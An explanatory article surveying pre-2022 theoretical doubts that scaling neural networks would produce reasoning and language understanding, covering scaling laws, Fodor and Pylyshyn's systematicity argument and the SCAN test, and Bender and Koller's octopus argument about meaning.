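# Theory-driven doubt that scaling neural networks would yield reasoning and language understanding

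## What was doubted, and what scaling means

Scaling, in artificial intelligence, means training the same general kind of neural network with more parameters, data and computation. Before 2022, many cognitive scientists, linguists and AI researchers expected scaling to stall well short of reasoning and language understanding. Their doubt was often theory-driven, meaning that it came from a theory about how minds combine ideas, where words get their meaning, or what a learner must have before it sees any data. This differs from doubt based on a measured trend, such as a curve of test scores that has begun to flatten.

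### Learning by predicting text

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by links. Each link has a number called a weight, and the weights make up nearly all of the network's parameters. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its link, adds up the products, and passes on a result. To train the network, a program feeds in an example, compares the output with the right answer, and uses a method called backpropagation to work out which way each weight should move to shrink the error. It then moves all the weights a little and goes on to the next example. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) note in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* that the basic idea has not changed since the field began.

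NETtalk, an early neural network, learned to turn print into speech. Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, reports that it was given several pages of text, along with the correct pronunciation of the middle letter in every string of seven characters. At first its output was noise. After many hours of training, its speech was easy for a native speaker to understand, even though nobody had programmed in any rules of pronunciation.

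A language model learns in the same way, but by predicting text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The right answer is the token that actually comes next, so nobody has to label anything, and the developer can train the network on as much text as they can collect. This stage is called pretraining. To produce text, the software picks a likely token, appends it, and runs the network again.

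OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a model trained only to predict the next word. OpenAI reasoned that varied text already contains demonstrations of many tasks, so a good enough predictor would learn some of them. GPT-2 could write a coherent page or more, though it sometimes described fires burning under water. Its successor, GPT-3, could also often perform a new task, such as three-digit arithmetic, when given worked examples in its input, typically 10 to 100, without any change to its weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues called this in-context learning in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020).

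The table compares these two with a 2026 Chinese model whose developer publishes its size. The GPT-3 figures come from Brown and colleagues and from a workshop report, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). The figures for the newest model come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| Model | Year | Parameters | Pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
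| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.5 billion | 8 million web pages, 40 gigabytes |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 570 gigabytes; training ran through 300 billion tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion, of which 49 billion are active for any one token | 33 trillion tokens |

The parameter count rose more than a hundredfold from GPT-2 to GPT-3. From GPT-3 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro it rose only ninefold, while the number of training tokens rose 110-fold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also uses fewer parameters per token than GPT-3. The Chinese company Moonshot AI reports a larger model, Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters (Kimi, 2026).

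Pretraining is also no longer the only stage of training. After pretraining, DeepSeek's developers trained separate specialist versions for mathematics, coding and other fields, first on chosen examples and then by reinforcement learning (training on rewards for good outputs). They then merged the specialists into one model. All such later training is called post-training, and whether it counts as "scaling" depends on how broadly one defines the word.

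### The case for scaling

The optimists had a measurement. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models of very different sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters, and recorded the loss of each. Loss here is the average, over a body of test text, of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. Lower is better. Where neither data nor training time was the bottleneck, the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters N:

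$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad N_c \approx 8.8 \times 10^{13}$$

Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Similar power laws held for data (exponent 0.095) and computation (0.050), while the network's shape, such as its ratio of depth to width, hardly mattered.

The equation predicts a loss of about 2.3 at GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters and about 1.6 at GPT-3's 175 billion. This means the probability the model assigns to the correct next token, as a geometric average, rises from about one in ten to about one in five. The forecast is precise, but it doesn't establish whether the larger model can do three-digit arithmetic. Kaplan and colleagues left it to later work to find out whether a lower loss improves performance on language tasks, and they suspected that the smooth curve might hide sudden changes in what models could do.

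The scaling law is an empirical fit, not a law of nature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, describes the fit as local, with a floor under the loss and a slope that can differ from one experimental setting to another. Kaplan and colleagues expected their 2020 equations to break down at or before a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. DeepSeek-V4-Pro exceeds both figures, though the comparison is loose because it uses so few of its parameters at once. The equations are a poor guide to models of that size. They also led the team to suggest that "big models may be more important than big data", but later growth did not follow that pattern.

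Optimists also cite *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by a leading researcher in reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI, researchers have repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a general method that can use more computation overtakes these programs. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton advised researchers to stop building in ideas about space, objects or other agents, and to build in only the methods that can discover such things, namely search and learning.

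Sutton's essay is strong as history, but it supports less than people sometimes claim. Chess and Go have exact rules and a clear winner, which makes search and self-play unusually effective. The vision networks Sutton praises keep some built-in structure, such as convolution, which applies the same small filter at every point of an image. The essay also never mentions language models, so one can accept all of it and still doubt that predicting text is the right thing to scale.

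Brown and colleagues, who built GPT-3, shared that doubt, and wrote in their section on limitations that scaling up pure prediction was "likely to hit limits". They pointed out that the training objective treats every token as equally important, that the model has no experience of video or physical interaction, and that it trains on far more text than a person sees in a lifetime. As remedies, they proposed learning goals from people, using reinforcement learning, and adding images. According to the 2021 workshop report, some attendees were more hopeful and expected the scaling trend to continue well beyond GPT-3.

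### Where the doubt came from

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who drew on Heidegger, Merleau-Ponty and the later Wittgenstein, doubted AI long before anyone was scaling neural networks. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) argued that digital programs leave out three things people do when they think: using information they are only half aware of, telling the essential from the accidental, and tolerating ambiguity. He divided intelligent activity into four areas and argued that real progress in two of them would require a quite different kind of computer, whose only known prototype was the brain.

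Dreyfus was then criticising AI built from explicit symbols and rules. When neural networks came back into fashion in the 1980s, he saw them as a vindication, because they could respond sensibly to a situation without holding a theory of it. He still did not expect them to succeed. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1988), written with his brother Stuart, noted that networks had trouble with stepwise problem solving and that their builders were merely confident of fixing this in time. The brothers also suspected that a network would have to share our needs, our emotions and something like our body before it generalised as we do. In 1992 Dreyfus wrote that the approach was probably just getting its "deserved chance to fail".

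The later arguments fall into three families. One, from philosophy, linguistics and cognitive psychology, concerns recombining known parts. Human thought is compositional, meaning that we handle a whole through its parts and how they fit together. Anyone who understands "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs", a fact known as systematicity. A program that works on symbols can do this automatically, because it can put any noun in either slot. A network that has only adjusted weights to fit examples is not guaranteed to, so on this view it may do well on sentences like those in its training data but fail on new arrangements of familiar words.

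A second family of doubts, from philosophy of language, linguistics and research on the role of the body in thought, concerns symbol grounding, the connection between words and the world. A child hears "cup" while holding one, whereas a model trained only on text encounters the word only alongside other words. Proponents argue that more text adds more examples of the same kind but no contact with the cup itself. Brown and colleagues made a mild version of this point when they listed images as a remedy. The stronger version holds that a text-only system has no meanings at all, however well it writes.

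Another family of doubts concerns built-in assumptions. Any set of examples fits many rules, and a learner's inductive bias is whatever leads it to prefer one of them. Griffiths and colleagues give the example of learners who are told that "1,2 -> 3" is valid. One may guess that "3,4 -> 5" is valid too, while another may guess "3,4 -> 3" because it reuses the characters of the original. Dreyfus illustrated the problem with a story about an army network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks in a forest, when it had really learned to tell sunny photographs from cloudy ones. The story may well be legend, but the problem is real. Developmental psychologists find that babies seem ready to track objects and look for causes, and linguists have long argued for a similar readiness to learn grammar. A person learns a language from something like 10 to 100 million words, while large models train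 on trillions, and Griffiths and colleagues take that gap as evidence that the models lack human-like biases. This view directly opposes *The Bitter Lesson*, because it calls for building in the assumptions that Sutton wants to leave out.

### The argument in four steps

These doubts have different sources but usually the same form: a capability needs some property, neural networks of this kind lack it, and more size and data will not supply it, so performance will stall. Each of these claims can be false while the others are true.

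Perhaps the capability doesn't need the property. In 1997 a chess computer beat Garry Kasparov by massive search, which is not how people play. In Sutton's account, researchers who had tried to program in human understanding of the game objected to the method for that reason.

One common reply to the 1988 argument about recombination was that neural networks may already be at least partly systematic. Griffiths and colleagues cite work showing that specialised networks could be more systematic than the critics had claimed.

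Training may also give a network inductive biases that its design lacks. A network with random starting weights has weak biases, but after pretraining it can learn a rule from a handful of examples. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that a pretrained network can have entirely different inductive biases from one trained from scratch. If so, experiments on small networks trained from scratch were poor evidence about large pretrained ones.

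Finally, performance can keep rising even if all three premises hold. The test may be easier than the capability it is meant to measure. Brown and colleagues raised this concern about benchmarks on which models nominally reached human level. Or developers may add the missing ingredient by some other route, as the GPT-3 team proposed to do, in which case the doubters' forecast was wrong even though they were right about the network.

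A failed forecast shows that something in the argument behind it was wrong, but finding the error takes further evidence. The error may differ between the arguments about grounding and those about recombination.

### Minds, machines and dates

People on both sides have also confused different kinds of claims, some of which are about how human minds work. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that the neural networks of the time were not viable models of human thought. A machine could fail as a model of human thought and still translate and write programs. Griffiths and colleagues also make a claim mainly about human minds, but they reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that modern networks undermine the old case for symbols in the mind.

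An in-principle claim is the claim that a kind of system cannot have some capability at all. Such claims are rarer than people tend to think. Dreyfus conceded in 1992 that nobody had proved even rule-based AI impossible; he made the weaker claim that he saw no reason to think it could succeed. An in-principle claim with no date or score attached can be refuted, if somebody builds the system, but not confirmed. Even then, its holder may reply that the system does not really understand.

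A dated forecast names a measurable outcome and a deadline. The best-known early attempt came from an optimist, Marvin Minsky, who led AI research at MIT. In the late 1960s he announced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. This prediction had a deadline but no measurable outcome, because "substantially solved" is not something one can measure. By 1982 Minsky was calling the problem one of the hardest science had ever taken on.

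Around 2020 the two sides were mostly predicting different things. The scaling laws predicted loss, which few people outside the field cared about. The doubters made claims about reasoning and understanding, which interested far more people, but they seldom said what score would prove them wrong. To compare the two, someone had to turn an argument about minds or machines into a test.

### Timeline, 1988 to 2026

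| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1988 | Fodor and Pylyshyn publish their argument against neural networks as models of thought; the Dreyfus brothers publish theirs about common sense and the body |
| 1992 | Hubert Dreyfus extends his critique of symbolic AI to neural networks |
| 2017 | Google researchers introduce the transformer, the network design behind GPT-2 and its successors |
| 2018 | Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni publish SCAN, a test of recombining known commands |
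| 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2; Sutton publishes *The Bitter Lesson*; François Chollet publishes the ARC puzzles, a test of learning new rules from few examples |
| 2020 | Kaplan and colleagues publish the scaling laws; OpenAI presents GPT-3; Emily Bender and Alexander Koller publish the octopus argument about meaning and text |
| 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2024 | OpenAI releases its first "reasoning" model, trained to write out long chains of thought before answering |
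| 2026 | DeepSeek and Moonshot AI publish models with more than a trillion parameters |

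## Combining known parts: Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument and the SCAN test

The argument about recombining known parts came closer to being a test than any of the other older arguments. It began in 1988 as a claim about human minds. In 2017 two researchers turned it into a set of 20,910 short commands that anyone could use to score a neural network. The networks of the day did very badly on the parts that mattered most to the argument.

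### The argument of 1988

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn began with the systematicity of language. Any native speaker of English who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. A tourist who has memorised a phrase book could easily know how to say only one of these, because one can learn any page without the others. Understanding a sentence involves thinking the thought it expresses, so they concluded that thought must be systematic too. They were prepared to bet that the same holds for animals, so that a creature that can learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle can also learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square.

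Fodor and Pylyshyn next argued that a "Classical" system would explain why anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. In such a system, the two thoughts have the same parts, and the mind handles thoughts according to how their parts fit together. They knew of no other explanation.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that neural networks have no such parts. To infer A from "A and B", a symbol machine writes down the expression "A&B", which literally contains "A", and one rule (from anything of the form P&Q, write P) covers every case. In a network, one node stands for "A and B", another stands for A, and activity passes along a link between them. The letter A appears in the first node's label but not in the node itself. A designer can therefore include this link and leave out the one from "C and D" to C. The design would just as easily allow an arbitrary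 restriction, such as drawing the inference only from premises acquired on Tuesdays. In their view, spreading each node over many units doesn't help, because the separate units don't stand for the parts of the thought.

They concluded that the human mind, at the level where it represents things, is not a network of this kind.

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that if nature wires both nodes into every brain, one must still say what enforces this, and that the only mechanism known to do so was a symbol system. *Systematicity redux*, a later philosophical paper, sets out the resulting dilemma. Networks fail as a theory of the mind if they cannot explain systematicity, and they are no alternative to a symbol system if they explain it by implementing one. Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to the second outcome, since an ordinary computer is also physically a network of elements passing electrical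 activity around, and it still works on symbols.

The argument depends on what a design guarantees, so it does not rule out a network that becomes systematic through training. A symbol system does not strictly guarantee systematicity either, since a programmer can write a grammar in which "John" may only be a subject. Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed only that a Classical theory would have to "go out of its way" to produce such gaps, whereas one should expect them in a network. The argument is therefore incomplete as a forecast about machines. It supports the claims that human thought needs systematicity and that the networks of 1988 lacked it, but it gives no reason to think that larger networks and more data could never produce it.

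### Smolensky's reply

Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, replied by showing how a network could hold structure without holding symbols. The state of a network is a vector, or list of numbers. If each word has its own vector and the network just adds them up, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get the same vector. Smolensky proposed giving each grammatical role a vector too, and multiplying each word's vector by its role's vector before adding. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) explain and test this proposal in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*.

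Let "cats" be (1, 2) and "dogs" be (3, 1), and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, the tensor product of each word with its role gives a small table of numbers, and the two sentences become

$$\text{cats chase dogs}=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{dogs chase cats}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying the first table by the subject vector gives back (1, 2), which is "cats". In this toy example, each word has its own column. With less convenient role vectors, every number in the table combines contributions from several words, but the same kind of calculation still recovers the words.

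Smolensky thought this let networks escape the dilemma, because the parts can be recovered without being present as separate pieces. Fodor argued that a part that exists only when a mathematician decomposes the vector cannot cause anything to happen in the network. Smolensky's work also left open whether an ordinary network would learn this structure from examples, since he had shown only how someone could design a network that had it.

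### A network that cannot copy odd numbers

People can apply a rule to anything, even words they don't know. Told "if glork then frum", and then "glork", they infer "frum". In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (1998) argued that the popular networks of the time could not learn to do this, because they would have to generalise outside the space of their training examples.

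His example is a network that learns to copy binary numbers. It is trained only on even numbers, which end in 0. For example, it learns to turn 1010 into 1010 and 0110 into 0110. It is then given an odd number, 1111. Most people would answer 1111, but the network outputs 1110.

The weight updates show why. Take a simple version with four input units, one for each digit $x_1$ to $x_4$, and four output units. Each output unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant $b_j$, and the function σ squashes the sum to a value between 0 and 1. After each example, training changes every weight in proportion to the error of its output unit and to the input on that link:

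$$y_j=\sigma\Big(b_j+\sum_i w_{ji}\,x_i\Big),\qquad \Delta w_{ji}=\eta\,(t_j-y_j)\,x_i$$

Here $t_j$ is the correct digit and η sets the size of the step. The constant changes as if it were a weight whose input is always 1.

If every weight and constant starts at 0, the input 1010 makes all four outputs 0.5. The first output should have been 1, so with η set to 1, its constant and its weights from the two active inputs each rise by 0.5. The last output should have been 0, so its corresponding constant and weights each fall by 0.5. The weight from the last input to the last output stays at 0, because the update multiplies the error by the input, which is 0.

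If the network is then given 1011, its last output unit adds −0.5 three times and nothing for the final digit, so it outputs σ(−1.5), or about 0.18. It would output the same value for 1010.

Each further even number trains the last output unit to stay off, and the weight that would have to carry the final digit never changes. What the other three output units learn about copying doesn't help, because it is stored in weights that feed only them. Adding a hidden layer doesn't solve the problem either, because the weights into the last output unit still change only in response to that unit's own error, and its correct answer in training is always 0. More training on even numbers therefore strengthens the network's error on odd ones.

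The even numbers fit two rules equally well, "copy everything" and "copy three digits and write 0", so which rule a network learns depends on its inductive bias. Marcus suggested that a design that implements symbol manipulation might avoid the problem. His result holds for the networks he analysed, but it depends on each position having its own weights. A transformer, the design behind GPT-3, applies the same weights at every position, so it can use what it learns about copying in one position at other positions. It also builds an unfamiliar word like "glork" from familiar tokens. Marcus's proof therefore doesn't apply to large language models, although people sometimes treated it as a general limit on neural networks.

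### The SCAN test

Testing whether a system has learned to combine parts requires controlling what it has already seen. The philosopher Gareth Evans described a way to do this in 1985, and Russin, Williams and colleagues note in *From Frege to ChatGPT* (2024) that it closely resembles later tests in machine learning. In his example, a language has ten names and ten predicates, which make 100 sentences. One speaker knows the 20 words and how to join them, while another has memorised the 100 sentences separately, and both behave identically on those sentences. If both are then taught one sentence containing a new name, only the first speaker will understand that name with the other nine predicates.

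*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017; published at a conference in 2018) introduced a test of this sort, called SCAN. A network reads a command and must write out the actions. "Jump left" means LTURN JUMP, and "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. The commands use 13 words, the answers use six actions, and each command has one right answer.

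They tested recurrent networks, which read a sequence one word at a time and were then the leading design for machine translation. One network turned the command into a vector and a second turned the vector into actions. They tried 180 variants, up to five times each, and varied what the training set left out.

| Test | Left out of training | Best average score |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
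| Longer sequences | All 3,920 commands that need 24 to 48 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | All longer commands containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | All longer commands containing "jump" | 1.2% |

Results on the random split show that these networks did more than memorise. After seeing only 4% of the commands, one of them got about 93% of the rest right. But in that test, nearly every phrase in a new command had already appeared in another command.

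The "jump" test turns Evans's example of a new name, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, into an experiment. In training, the network saw "jump" many times but only on its own, while it saw "walk", "run" and "look" in every kind of combination. It then failed on "jump twice". It did much better on "turn left", because the action LTURN also occurs in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left". JUMP was the right answer only to "jump" by itself. Marcus's account of weight updates suggests that the network failed because JUMP was a wrong answer to every other training command, so training made the network less likely to produce it. The network also had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs. On a scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, the vectors for "run" and "look" scored 0.73, while "jump" scored 0.15 with its closest match.

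Some of the successes were odd too. In the "turn left" test, one network handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but got "jump right and turn left" wrong. It's hard to imagine a person following the first command but not the second.

Lake and Baroni conceded that the "jump" test might be unfair, because nothing in the training data showed that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. So they added some longer commands with "jump" to the training data. With 8 of them, the network got 38.3% of the remaining ones right, with 16 it got 77.8%, and with 32 it got 88.4%. This looks like gradual learning from examples, since a system that had grasped the rule for "twice" would not have needed the added commands.

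Lake and Baroni also drew a practical conclusion that Fodor and Pylyshyn had not. Systematicity makes learning efficient, so its absence probably helps explain why networks need so much data. As a small demonstration, they trained an English-to-French network on data that included the sentence "I am daxy" a thousand times, with its French translation. The network then correctly translated only one of eight simple variations, which included "he is daxy" and "you are not daxy". It got all eight right for "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions in the training data.

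Other researchers questioned whether SCAN measured the right thing. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) responded directly that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) proposed fairer tests with new arrangements of well-practised words, such as "jump around right". *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) recounts that these tests produced much more evidence of generalisation, but not enough to change the overall conclusion. Convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones, but their mistakes were still unsystematic.

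SCAN was weak evidence about scaling because the networks it tested were small and had no pretraining. They had between 25 and 400 units in each layer, and the larger ones weren't always better. The best network on longer sequences had a single layer of 50 units. The first perfect scores did come from the kind of system the doubters recommended. Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, credit them to several programs from 2020 and 2021 that worked out SCAN's grammar in symbolic form.

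### From 16% to 99.7%

Large language models caught up in 2022, but only with a particular kind of prompt. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) gave the longer-sequences test to code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family, without further training. It scored 16.7% with ordinary worked examples in the prompt and 16.2% with a chain of thought, in which the examples also spell out the intermediate steps. With their own method, least-to-most prompting, it scored 99.7%.

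The method has two stages. The first prompt contains 8 examples of breaking a long command into shorter ones, so that "look around right thrice and walk twice" becomes "look right", "look around right", "look around right thrice" and "walk twice". The second contains 14 examples of turning commands into actions. The model then works through the short commands in order, and each answer goes into the prompt for the next one.

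A strong objection is that the prompt supplied the structure the test was meant to detect. Zhou and colleagues intended the 14 examples to "fully cover the semantics" of SCAN, and people who knew the grammar wrote the 8 decompositions. The model answered in a shorthand, such as "LOOK" times 2, which a small program then expanded (though the model could do the expansion almost perfectly when shown how). The method also solved the "jump" test, but one of the 14 examples is "jump left", so the model had already seen "jump" combined with another word, which the original test forbids.

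With the chain-of-thought prompt, which contained the same 14 examples, the model still scored only 16.2%, so knowing what every word does was not enough. The improvement came from showing the model how to break a command into parts.

The prompt cannot fully explain the result, however. With the same prompts, an older model, code-davinci-001, scored 60.7%, and text-davinci-002 scored 76.0% on a sample of 100 commands. code-davinci-002 also had to generalise from 22 examples to thousands of commands, putting any verb into any slot. Lake and Baroni had identified the ability to extract such rules as the fundamental thing networks lacked, and their own networks had trained on 16,990 commands in this test. code-davinci-002 probably hadn't just memorised SCAN from the web, because then ordinary prompting should have worked too. So the result refutes the claim that a neural network cannot apply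 a rule to new combinations, though it doesn't show that the model would have found the decomposition by itself.

SCAN commands are also unusually easy to break into parts, like arithmetic expressions. Drozdov and colleagues moved on to CFQ, which involves turning English questions into database queries, and COGS, which involves translating sentences into a logical notation. In these tests, the same phrase can need different translations in different sentences. Their system had the language model parse each sentence in several steps, then selected stored examples with a similar structure. It scored 95% on CFQ, where the best earlier system had scored below 91%, and 99.2% on COGS. For CFQ it used about 1% of the training data. But people had put much more work into the procedure around the model than SCAN required, so the objection about borrowed structure is stronger here.

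### Learning to recombine

In 2023 SCAN's creators tried to train the ability into the network itself through meta-learning, which means training a network on many small tasks so that it becomes good at learning new ones. Each task, or episode, has its own invented language, with eight made-up words and coloured dots for meanings. The network sees a few phrases with their translations and must translate new phrases. It cannot rely on memorised word meanings, because they change with each episode. After 100,000 episodes, a standard transformer matched or exceeded people in the researchers' evaluation, and they presented the result as an answer to the 1988 challenge.

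Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, found that 179 of the 200 test episodes used a combination of operations that had already occurred in training, if one ignores which made-up word stands for which operation. The network might therefore have memorised the common patterns and learned only to work out which word goes with which operation. The researchers also ran the trained network ten times on every question. In its three worst episodes it got 41%, 52% and 54% right. In the worst, it kept confusing the made-up words for "twice" and "thrice".

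The overlap is a weakness, but it shows only that memorised patterns could explain the score. Learning what each new word does from a handful of examples and then using it in new phrases is already a good part of what the "jump" test required. The three episodes are the worst of 200, and in one of them the only example of the "twice" word also contained the "thrice" word, which could confuse a person too. The errors do count against a claim that the network learned rules, since a system that had learned a rule would apply it every time. Woydt and colleagues conclude that neural networks in general have not yet learned systematic composition, which is a broad conclusion to draw from new tests of one small network.

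Russin and colleagues also point out that refuting Fodor and Pylyshyn would take a training method that reliably produces systematic networks, since Fodor and Pylyshyn always allowed that somebody could build one. Russin and colleagues think ordinary pretraining may be such a method, or something like it, because predicting varied text can be seen as a kind of meta-learning.

### Parts inside the network, variety in the data

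Research from 2026 bears directly on whether trained networks have parts. McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, examined seven language models, from the largest version of GPT-2 to newer models with up to 27 billion parameters. They fitted a formula of Smolensky's type, words multiplied by roles, to approximate the vectors inside each model. When they replaced the real vectors with these approximations, the models' behaviour hardly changed.

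They could also edit the parts. When they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". This addresses Fodor's complaint that such parts can't cause anything. The formula also worked for combinations it had not been fitted to, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence.

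If this holds up, the claim that networks of this kind lack the property is false for these models, at least on the tasks tested, which covered arithmetic, logic, code and language. The models developed the structure without anyone designing it in. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still say that the networks turned out to implement a symbol system, which they had allowed was possible. McCoy and colleagues partly agree, since they take their results to suggest that symbolic structure is important for intelligent behaviour. On that reading, the 1988 view of the mind could still be right even though the expectation that neural networks would stall was wrong.

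But a network with parts in the right places may still fail on some new combinations. Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, cite a survey in which researchers still regarded robust compositional behaviour as an open problem. Their experiment suggests that success depends heavily on how varied the training data is. They used a version of SCAN with eight verbs, in which every command joins two phrases with "and" or "after". One verb never appears on a certain side of the joining word in training but always appears there in the test.

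What they varied was the mix of verbs on the other side, which they measured by its entropy, where p(v) is the share of each verb:

$$H=-\sum_{v}p(v)\log_2 p(v)$$

H is 0 if the same verb always appears there and 3 bits if all eight appear equally often. Recurrent, convolutional and transformer networks with no special machinery for composition kept improving as H rose. The number of different training examples did not account for the improvement. This fits Lake and Baroni's finding that the network could use "jump" once its training data included the word in enough different commands. It also means that more data helps little if the parts keep appearing in the same combinations.

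For comparison, Wold and colleagues included a network designed with the built-in assumption that all verbs work alike, which lets it solve the task even when H is low. They propose judging progress by whether networks can succeed at low entropy without such built-in assumptions.

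## Meaning from text alone: the octopus argument

In SCAN, every word already stood for an action, and the networks only had to combine the words correctly. The symbol grounding doubt is about how words come to stand for anything, so it would apply even to a network that combined words perfectly.

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a room containing rule books and a person who knows no Chinese. Chinese speakers outside pass in questions. The person looks up the characters by shape, follows the rules, and passes back answers that read as if a Chinese speaker had written them. Searle argued that nobody in the room understands Chinese, and that a computer running a program wouldn't understand it either. Many critics replied that the person and the rule books together understand Chinese, even if the person doesn't. Searle's Chinese room argument assumes that the answers are good, so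 it gives no reason to expect a program to fail at anything.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words. Harnad concluded that some words must get their connection to the world through dealings with the things they name before definitions can explain the others. He first raised the problem for programs that work on symbols, but *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that a similar one arises for language models trained only on text.

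### The octopus and the bear

Two computational linguists, Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the problem to language models, by which they meant any system trained only to predict strings. They call any observable piece of language "form": marks on a page, bytes in a file, movements of the mouth or hands. A communicative intent is what a speaker uses the form to achieve, and it concerns something outside language. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants an actual window open. Meaning is then a relation between the two,

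$$M \subseteq E \times I,$$

where E is the set of expressions and I the set of intents. M contains the pair (e, i) if a speaker can use e to convey i, and to understand e is to work out i. Listeners rely partly on a word's conventional meaning, which stays constant from one use to the next, and partly on what they know about the situation. If a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the listener has to work out that this means putting a hand inside the coat.

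A model's training text contains many expressions but none of the intents behind them. Bender and Koller conclude that the model cannot learn which intent goes with which expression, however much text it is trained on.

To illustrate this, they imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

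The octopus manages small talk because its replies only have to fit the conversation. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. But it has noticed that B often answered similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that, and A may well accept it. Then an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. To give a useful reply, the octopus would have to connect words to real things and work out something new, and Bender and Koller expect it to fail.

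They tried the request on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, as the opening of a story in which a survivalist gives advice. In the first five continuations, the advice included punching the bear with a stick and running to the store, holding the sticks over one's head, and strapping them to one's chest. They also had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals". It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

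### Having no meaning and getting caught

The paper makes two easily confused claims. The first is that a model trained only on text does not learn meaning. The second is that such a model therefore "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, describes the second claim as the view that more complicated questions would necessarily reveal how shallow the octopus's understanding is. Searle did not claim this, since the person in his Chinese room never gives a bad answer.

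If meaning is a link between language and something outside it, a model trained only on language cannot learn meaning. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) accepts this proof for that definition, but points out that a translation program could then build a rich, structured model of the world from text, use it to interpret every sentence, and still count as translating without meaning. The claim therefore gives no grounds for predicting how a model will score on a test, and no score could count against it.

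Other definitions of meaning lead to other answers. The philosopher Gottlob Frege pointed out that "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense, roughly the way each phrase presents the planet. According to *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025), one can argue that language models carry meaning if meaning includes sense as well as reference. These differences in definition may help explain why researchers split about evenly in a 2022 survey on whether a text-only model could ever understand language.

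A language model's lack of intentions is distinct from its lack of contact with the world. A camera might give a model that contact, but would not by itself give it an intention to say anything. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* bases its case on intentions, arguing that language models cannot plausibly have the right kind. It also grants that people can get true beliefs, and even knowledge, from what the models write. So someone can deny that the outputs have meaning and still expect them to be useful.

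The claim about getting caught is a forecast, and on arithmetic it had already failed when Bender and Koller presented their paper in July 2020. OpenAI had published GPT-3's results, including those on three-digit arithmetic, that May, and GPT-3 was a pure language model by Bender and Koller's definition.

Current models routinely complete the sum with "eight". They also give usable advice about the bear, such as not running, backing away slowly and keeping the longest stick between oneself and the animal. The best answer depends on the species. The usual advice in North America is to fight back if a black bear attacks, but to play dead if a brown bear attacks in self-defence. GPT-2 plainly failed the bear question, but the question is a poor test because Bender and Koller didn't name the species or say what a good answer would be.

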